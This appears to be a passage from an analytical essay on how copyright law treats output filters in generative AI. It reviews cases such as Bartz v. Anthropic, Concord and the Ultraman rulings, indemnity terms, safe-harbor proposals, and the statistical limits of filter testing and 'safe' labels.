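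A filter would help a developer defend against a claim of inducement. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the file-sharing case that established this theory of liability, the Supreme Court treated the defendants' failure to develop filtering tools as further evidence that they intended users to infringe. It added that this failure could not establish liability by itself if the product also had substantial lawful uses. Midjourney's lack of a filter should therefore support the studios' case only if they have other evidence that Midjourney encouraged infringement.

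A filter could hurt the developer on vicarious liability, because software that can block a picture of Batman shows that the developer can control what users generate. The studios would still have to show that the developer profits directly from the infringement. In the Cox case, the appeals court rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, but the studios could argue that people subscribe partly to make pictures of famous characters.

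Some contributory claims have survived early rulings. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two. One court allowed a claim that NVIDIA had given customers scripts specifically for downloading a dataset that included pirated books. Another allowed a photographer's claims against Twitter, which had allegedly ignored more than 100 notices about particular pictures. Both courts decided only whether the cases could proceed. Still, a developer who installs a filter and then ignores reports of specific failures would be taking a risk.

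### How *Bartz* treated output filtering

*Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) is the clearest American example of a filter helping a developer. Authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books almost verbatim, but Anthropic had placed software between the models and users to stop infringing outputs, and the authors did not claim that any had reached a user. Alsup compared the software to the limits Google Books places on how much of a book a reader can see.

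Alsup ruled that the training was fair use and said the case would have been different if users had seen infringing outputs. He separately held that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the parties settled soon afterward, according to BakerHostetler's *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The settlement was for $1.5 billion, and the filter did not protect Anthropic from the piracy claim behind it.

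Alsup also did not test the filter. The authors had not challenged the outputs, so he had no reason to ask how many copied passages it missed or whether it caught close paraphrases. His ruling is good authority that the absence of infringing outputs helps a developer defend training, but it gives little guidance on how good a filter has to be. Whitford (2026), in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test*, makes the related point that infringing outputs may undermine the industry's claim that training is fair use. A filter may therefore be more useful to a developer in defending training than in answering claims about particular outputs.

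### The Concord guardrails

In the first *Concord* case, the publishers asked for an order to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics. The parties settled that request, and the court approved their agreement in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. It could change them as long as it did not make them materially less effective. The publishers could report failures to Anthropic and take unresolved disputes to the court. The agreement used the existing guardrails as its standard and did not set an acceptable error rate.

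The publishers also asked the court to stop Anthropic from using their lyrics in training, but Judge Eumi Lee refused in March 2025. According to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, she was concerned that an order would be hard to enforce because the list of songs was huge and kept growing. A court that ordered a developer to filter outputs would face much the same problem if the filter relied on a reference set, since someone has to specify which works belong in the set.

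In October 2025 Judge Lee allowed the publishers' secondary claims against Anthropic to proceed, partly because the publishers argued that Anthropic would not have built guardrails for lyrics unless it knew that users were obtaining them. She found only that this allegation was plausible, although Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* says she ruled that the guardrails "prove" Anthropic's knowledge. Under *Cox*, decided since then, knowledge alone is not enough for contributory infringement, and the publishers have dropped their secondary claims. Knowledge can still matter to whether direct infringement was willful.

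In 2025 the publishers said that Anthropic had developed guardrails before they sued. In their 2026 motion for summary judgment, they said it added copyright guardrails only after the suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different guardrails. A developer may face criticism whenever it adds a guardrail, either for having known about the problem if it acts early or for being slow if it acts late.

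The motion also raises complaints that a lyrics filter can't fully resolve. The publishers object to exact lyrics, distorted versions and new AI-written lyrics that compete with human songwriters. A word-matching filter can catch the first kind and some of the second. It should let the third through if the lyrics copy no protected expression, but the publishers argue that such lyrics flood the market and weaken Anthropic's fair use defense for training. Lee complained at a hearing that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She had not ruled on the motion by late October 2026.

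In the second *Concord* case, Anthropic argued that the publishers had not identified any infringing output. In November Lee dismissed claims against the company and its chief executive but let the publishers amend their complaint (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*). If a filter makes infringing outputs hard to find, a plaintiff may struggle to plead a claim about them, even if no court has ruled that the filter is adequate.

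### What agencies and foreign courts expect

The US Copyright Office gave guardrails some weight in its pre-publication report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. Courts deciding fair use consider, among other things, how much of a work the defendant used. Training usually involves copying entire works, but the Office thought this should count less against a developer that effectively prevents its model from giving protected material to the public. It discussed filters on prompts and outputs, as well as instructions to the model, and acknowledged disagreement about how well they work. The report doesn't bind courts and sets no threshold for how effective guardrails must be.

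The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign its copyright chapter to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. These companies must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn against them in the documentation. The commitment on safeguards applies even when another company builds the final product. But the code is voluntary and does not specify what error rate is proportionate, and signing it does not establish that a company has complied with copyright law.

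Chinese courts have been the most specific about filtering. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the operator of a website had directly infringed the rights in the character Ultraman by using another company's model to generate pictures of him. The operator had started blocking the word "Ultraman", but related words still produced similar pictures. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and ordered the operator to improve its keyword filtering and other measures until ordinary Ultraman-related prompts no longer produced substantially similar pictures.

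This is closer to a performance standard than anything an American court has set. Under it, a keyword filter is judged by the pictures that still get through, even if the operator has blocked a name. But it applies to only one character and doesn't define an ordinary prompt. It also relies on substantial similarity, so someone still has to make the legal judgment the filter was supposed to automate.

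The Hangzhou courts took a different approach later in 2024. Users of another platform had uploaded small add-on models trained on Ultraman, which others could use to generate pictures of him. The courts held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, rather than for infringing directly, because it should have known about the infringement and had not taken necessary measures. It had to pay 30,000 yuan. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) calls this kind of approach more fault-based, since it considers how involved the provider was and how much control it had over prompts and outputs. A good filter is more likely to prevent liability under this approach than under the Guangzhou court's.

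The table compares what each source required.

| Source | What it required | Of whom | Definition of an adequate filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Nothing, though filtering supported fair use | – | None |
| *Concord* agreement | Keep existing guardrails and apply them to new models | Anthropic | No less effective than the existing ones |
| Copyright Office report | Nothing, but effective guardrails favor fair use | – | None |
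| EU code | Technical safeguards and a ban or warning about infringing uses | Companies that sign the copyright chapter | "Appropriate and proportionate" |
| Guangzhou ruling | Better keyword filtering and other measures | The website | Ordinary prompts produce no substantially similar Ultraman picture |
| Hangzhou rulings | Reasonable measures against infringement it should have known about | The platform | Depends on the circumstances |

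None of them set a general error rate or limited how much lawful material a filter may block.

### When a customer has to keep the filter on

Filters have a more predictable effect in contracts. Several AI companies offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to defend them against copyright claims over outputs and pay any resulting damages. A customer who turns off a filter can lose this protection.

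| Provider | What the indemnity covers | Must the customer keep filters on? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copyright claims over outputs from paid Copilot products and OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service | Yes, and Azure customers must also add certain safeguards that Microsoft specifies |
| OpenAI | Intellectual property claims over outputs, for business and API customers | Yes, and they must not ignore relevant safety or citation features |
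| Google Cloud | Intellectual property claims over training data and over outputs from listed services | Yes for outputs, and they must not ignore source citations |

The promises have other exceptions. OpenAI and Google exclude outputs that a customer knew or should have known were likely to infringe, and Microsoft excludes customers who try to produce infringing material. A company that asked for Mario by name and put him in an advertisement would probably not be covered. Individuals using free versions generally have no protection. Providers sometimes revise their terms, so a customer should check which services its contract covers.

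An indemnity affects who pays for a copyright claim but not whether the output infringes. A novelist could still sue a publisher that printed a copied chapter, even if Microsoft paid the publisher's legal bills. The contract gives the publisher a reason to leave the filter on, but the novelist cannot use the contract to demand a better filter.

### Should a reasonable filter limit liability?

*Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the law could offer safe harbors to developers who use strong technical safeguards. A safe harbor is a rule that protects defendants who meet certain conditions. The best argument for one is that current law gives developers mixed incentives. A filter can support a fair use defense and reduce damages, but a plaintiff can also use it as evidence of knowledge or control. Legal credit for a reasonable filter would make it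 less risky to invest in one, particularly for a small developer that could not survive a large award of statutory damages.

American law already has a model in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects online services from liability for certain user activity if they meet conditions such as removing infringing material when notified and having a policy for terminating repeat infringers' accounts. These protections probably do not cover pictures that a service generates itself, because the provision on hosted material concerns what users choose to store. They also do not require services to search for infringement in advance, so Congress would need to write new conditions for filters.

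The objection is that a safe harbor would make authors bear the losses from the filter's mistakes. Suppose a service would produce 1,000 infringing pictures a day without a filter, and its filter stops 95 percent of them. If that filter qualified as reasonable, the owners of the works copied in the other 50 would lose a remedy they have now. Many of those owners might be small publishers and independent artists, since filters recognize famous characters more easily. They would also have less money to monitor the service and report failures.

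*Cox* also complicates the argument for a safe harbor. Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to meet the 1998 law's conditions because they no longer face a realistic risk of secondary liability. If courts decide that users make the copies, AI companies would be in a similar position, and a safe harbor would give them little reason to improve their filters. A safe harbor would be valuable to AI companies if courts held them directly liable, but authors would then also have more to lose from it.

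A safe harbor that counted only missed infringements would also encourage developers to block too much. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a case about platforms that host users' uploads, the EU's Court of Justice said that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. A rule for generative AI could require developers to publish how often their filters block lawful requests.

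In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, Foong (2025) proposes keeping copyright's idea–expression distinction as it is and adding separate regulation based on unfair competition. Such regulation could require guardrails against copying an artist's distinctive style or a recognizable character built up over a body of work. This would avoid extending copyright to style, but users would still lose access to material that copyright leaves free, so lawmakers would have to justify that loss on other grounds.

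More limited credit seems better than a full safe harbor. A developer that published both error rates and fixed reported failures quickly could face lower statutory damages, while authors kept the right to recover their actual losses and to get a court order stopping further copying. Developers would then have a reason to build good filters, and authors would not bear all the losses when those filters fail.

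## What may be claimed for an output that passed

What a provider tells customers about filtered outputs can create false assurance, the belief that an output is lawful because it passed a technical check that does not test lawfulness. Getty Images, in *Generate new AI images or modify our creative imagery*, promises that pictures from its generator "will not include recognizable characters, logos, and other IPs". A customer who believes this has little reason to check a picture before printing it on merchandise.

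### Five claims behind a "safe" label

Passing a filter is good evidence that an output does not infringe only if all five of these claims are true.

| Claim | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The reference set contained the earlier work | The work is a small publisher's comic that nobody added |
| The detector would have caught a copy | The character appears in an unusual pose |
| The score tracks the legal test | The filter counts shared words, but the output copies a plot |
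| The court uses that test | The filter compares protected elements, but a jury in New York goes by an ordinary observer's impression |
| Nothing relevant changed after the check | A designer adds a red cap and a mustache to a generic plumber |

The last claim can fail even if the filter works perfectly. Someone could ask for a novel's plot one chapter at a time, get 20 short summaries that each pass, and publish them together as a detailed retelling. The customer's use of an output also matters, because a picture that is fair use in a film review may not be on a lunchbox.

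Adobe's contracts allow for this. According to the *Firefly Legal FAQs* (2024), the indemnity for Adobe's Firefly image generator did not cover claims arising from a customer's edits, even those made with Adobe software, or from the context in which the customer used the picture. The *PSLT* (2026), Adobe's terms for other companies' models, covers only "unmodified" output.

Even if each of the five claims held 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones held, all five would hold only 77 percent of the time. The filter would then fail in nearly a quarter of the cases where someone needed it. The share of released outputs that infringe would be lower than that, because most outputs copy nothing and would be lawful without any filter.

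### How many infringing outputs remain

Suppose that a service without a filter would release a million outputs, and that 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are substantially similar to protected works. The 1 percent is an assumption. Hoag and colleagues measured rates at Sony AI, but those can't be used here because all their prompts targeted known subjects.

Let *c* be the share of those 10,000 outputs that copy a work in the reference set, and *r* the share of such copies that the detector catches. Then:

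infringing outputs released = 10,000 × (1 − *cr*)

| Copied work is in the reference set | Detector catches | Infringing outputs released |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% (as in Sony AI's test) | 3,120 |
| 80% | 95% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 99% | 2,080 |
| 95% | 95% | 975 |

Once the detector catches 95 percent, adding missing works to the reference set helps much more than improving the detector further. A provider that reports only its detector's accuracy may therefore leave out the larger source of error.

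With the second row's figures, the provider could truthfully advertise that about 99.8 percent of its released outputs do not infringe. But 99 percent would not have infringed even without the filter. The number of infringing outputs that remain is more informative. Few of them would lead to a lawsuit, though, because many users never publish what they generate and owners do not find every copy.

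### What a clean test proves

A provider might instead test its released outputs and report that it found no infringement. Suppose lawyers examine 300 random outputs and find no infringement. If 1 percent of all released outputs infringed, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The test therefore gives reasonable grounds to believe that the true rate is below 1 percent, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

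In general, the highest rate *p* that is consistent with *n* clean results, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the solution to:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large *n*, this is approximately 3/*n*. A thousand clean results are compatible with an infringement rate of up to 0.3 percent, or 3,000 outputs in a million. The lawyers would have to examine 30,000 outputs and find no infringement to show that the rate is no more than 100 in a million.

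Even this limit holds only if the lawyers recognize every infringing output, and they may not know the small publisher's comic either. If they notice only 80 percent of infringing outputs, the limit rises to about 3.75/*n*. The sample must also come from ordinary use of the current product. A test that found no infringement in last year's model, or in outputs from prompts that the provider's own staff wrote, is weak evidence of what customers will get today.

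### When a system optimizes against its own judge

An automated judge's score becomes less informative when the system uses it to choose what to release. Suppose a group of lawyers would rate a picture's similarity to Mario at 0.6, and the system releases anything its judge scores below 0.4. Suppose also that the judge's scores match the lawyers' on average, but its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The picture then has about a 2 percent chance of passing.

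Now suppose the system generates 20 pictures, all as similar to Mario as the first, and releases the one with the lowest score if it is below 0.4. If the errors are independent, the chance that an infringing picture gets through is about 37 percent. A score of 0.39, which was fairly strong evidence when the system checked one picture, is much weaker evidence when it is the lowest of 20, because the system has selected the picture whose score the judge's error lowered the most.

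Rewriting the prompt in response to the judge's reasons, as CopyJudge does, could make this worse. If the judge relies too heavily on Mario's red cap, the system may change the cap and leave the mustache, gloves and overalls. The score would then mostly measure whether the picture has a red cap.

The provider can get a more independent estimate from a second judge that plays no part in generation. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work* (Litvak, 2026) suggests how much this could help. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Combining judges would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

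A provider could test its own filter with the same method, by planting known copies among ordinary outputs and counting how many get through. It should not then tune the generator against the second judge, because that would make the judge's scores unreliable in the same way.

### Whether users check less carefully

False assurance matters most if people stop checking for themselves. No published study seems to have tested whether people look less carefully for copyright problems when a tool labels an output safe. The closest good evidence concerns automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

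Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them all without AI, then again at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system's results on the screen.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 67% | 86% |
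| Average time for two readings | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Individual radiologists changed a positive reading to a negative one 168 times and made the opposite change six times. In about a third of the changes to negative, the woman had cancer. This is worrying for copyright reviewers because a "safe" label on a picture is similar to an AI result that a mammogram looks healthy.

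This is one small study, though, and the session with AI always came second. The AI also corrected many false alarms. A reviewer using a copyright filter might likewise block fewer lawful outputs but miss more infringing ones.

Wrong advice can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw suggested ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A copyright filter would build trust in the same way, because most of the outputs it passes are harmless.

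The size of the effect depends on the task and on who is accountable for mistakes, so a publisher's lawyer may be more careful than a student making a poster. Software developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) disagreed about whether AI coding tools had made them pay less attention to security, though one said, "I become lazy with AI tools".

Adding a disclaimer may not help much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Explicit warnings about this tendency made them see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

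Even without a "safe" label, a filter that flags only risky pictures could make the unflagged ones look approved. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

A more promising approach is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the filter's result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that this reduces overreliance in AI-assisted decisions. This approach takes more time, so a provider would probably use it only for outputs that a customer plans to publish.

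### How researchers and vendors describe their results

Researchers who test copyright safeguards usually avoid legal conclusions, as Hoag and colleagues did. Cohen likewise writes, "We make no claims or conclusions of law."

Vendors make bolder claims. An Adobe executive called Firefly "totally and completely commercially safe", but then conceded that the risk is never zero, which is why Adobe offers indemnification, according to Futurism's *The risk is never zero, hence why we offer indemnification*.

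Adobe's *AI Studio* (2026), a help page, explains that "commercially safe" means Adobe had permission or rights to use the training data, indemnifies customers for the output, and lets them use it in commercial projects. None of this involves comparing the finished picture with other people's works. Even licensed training data can contain other people's protected expression.

On the same page, Adobe warns that it cannot verify whether outputs from other companies' models contain third parties' intellectual property, but the comparison table lists those outputs, like Firefly's, as "Eligible for commercial use". A customer who reads only the table could mistake the vendor's permission for an assurance that the output infringes no one else's rights.

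Adobe's "commercially safe" is a reasonable description of an indemnified product for a business that cares mainly about who will pay if someone sues. But most people would take "safe" to describe the picture itself.

Getty Images' *Unlock endless possibilities for ideation & content creation* uses better wording, describing the generator as "designed to prevent the inclusion of" recognizable characters and logos. That can be true even if the generator sometimes fails, whereas a single recognizable logo would disprove Getty's promise elsewhere that pictures "will not include" any.

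### The case for a risk score

The best reply to the false-assurance argument is that its proponents demand more of software than anyone demands of lawyers. A lawyer who clears a film script has not read every earlier script and cannot be sure what a jury will decide, but studios still find the advice useful. Cohen argues that users have no feasible, general way to tell with confidence whether a particular output infringes, so without a software check many would be guessing.

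A score can be useful even if it is far too inaccurate to certify anything. Suppose that 1,000 of a million outputs infringe and that a provider can have people review only 10,000. If it picks them at random, the reviewers will see about ten infringing outputs. If it picks the 10,000 with the highest scores, and half of the infringing outputs are among them, the reviewers will see 500.

The score is even more useful if it is calibrated, meaning that about 2 percent of the outputs given a 2 percent risk of infringement do infringe. Each customer could then decide how much risk to accept. Without thousands of verdicts, the provider would have to calibrate the score against lawyers' opinions and tell customers that it had done so.

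Calibration is hardest for the lowest risk scores, where customers most want reassurance. If reviewers find no problems in 3,000 low-scoring outputs, the 3/*n* rule supports a claim that the risk is below one in 1,000, but not that it is below one in a million. The provider should report the limit its tests support, even if the software produces a smaller number.

This reply justifies risk scores but not a "safe" label, which hides the uncertainty that a careful lawyer would explain to a client.

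### Wording and records

The table gives examples of what a provider could say. The numbers are invented, and the provider would need evidence for each claim.

| A provider could defend | It could not defend |
|---|---|
| "On December 1 we compared this picture with 40,000 characters and found no match above our cutoff. We did not check other works." | "This picture is copyright-safe." |
| "Lawyers reviewed 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and found none that they thought infringed. The true rate could be as high as one in 1,000." | "Testing proved that our model does not infringe." |
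| "We trained this model only on licensed and public-domain works." | "Our outputs cannot infringe because we licensed our training data." |
| "We will pay covered claims over the unedited picture. Have a lawyer review it before a major campaign." | "Use and edit this picture however you like, with no legal risk." |

The defensible versions are less attractive as advertising, but they tell the customer what is left to check. A human reviewer also needs a record of how the output came about:

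- the prompt, any uploaded material and the model version
- the closest matches from the reference set, shown beside the output, with their scores and the cutoff
- the date of the reference set and the kinds of work it leaves out
- how many earlier versions the filter rejected, and whether the system used the same judge to improve them
- the reviewer's decision before seeing the score, any later change and the reasons for it
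- edits made after the check, and where the customer plans to use the result

The reviewer's reasons could follow the four questions that Haviv and colleagues propose. These records, like the filter itself, could help or hurt the provider in court, depending on whether the provider acted on high scores.

The provider should also withdraw a claim when the evidence for it goes out of date. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that experts had checked, warns that people can keep trusting a label after the checking behind it has become cursory, for example because the volume of material has grown or the model has changed. The provider should check again after a new model version, a different reference set or a substantial edit to the picture.
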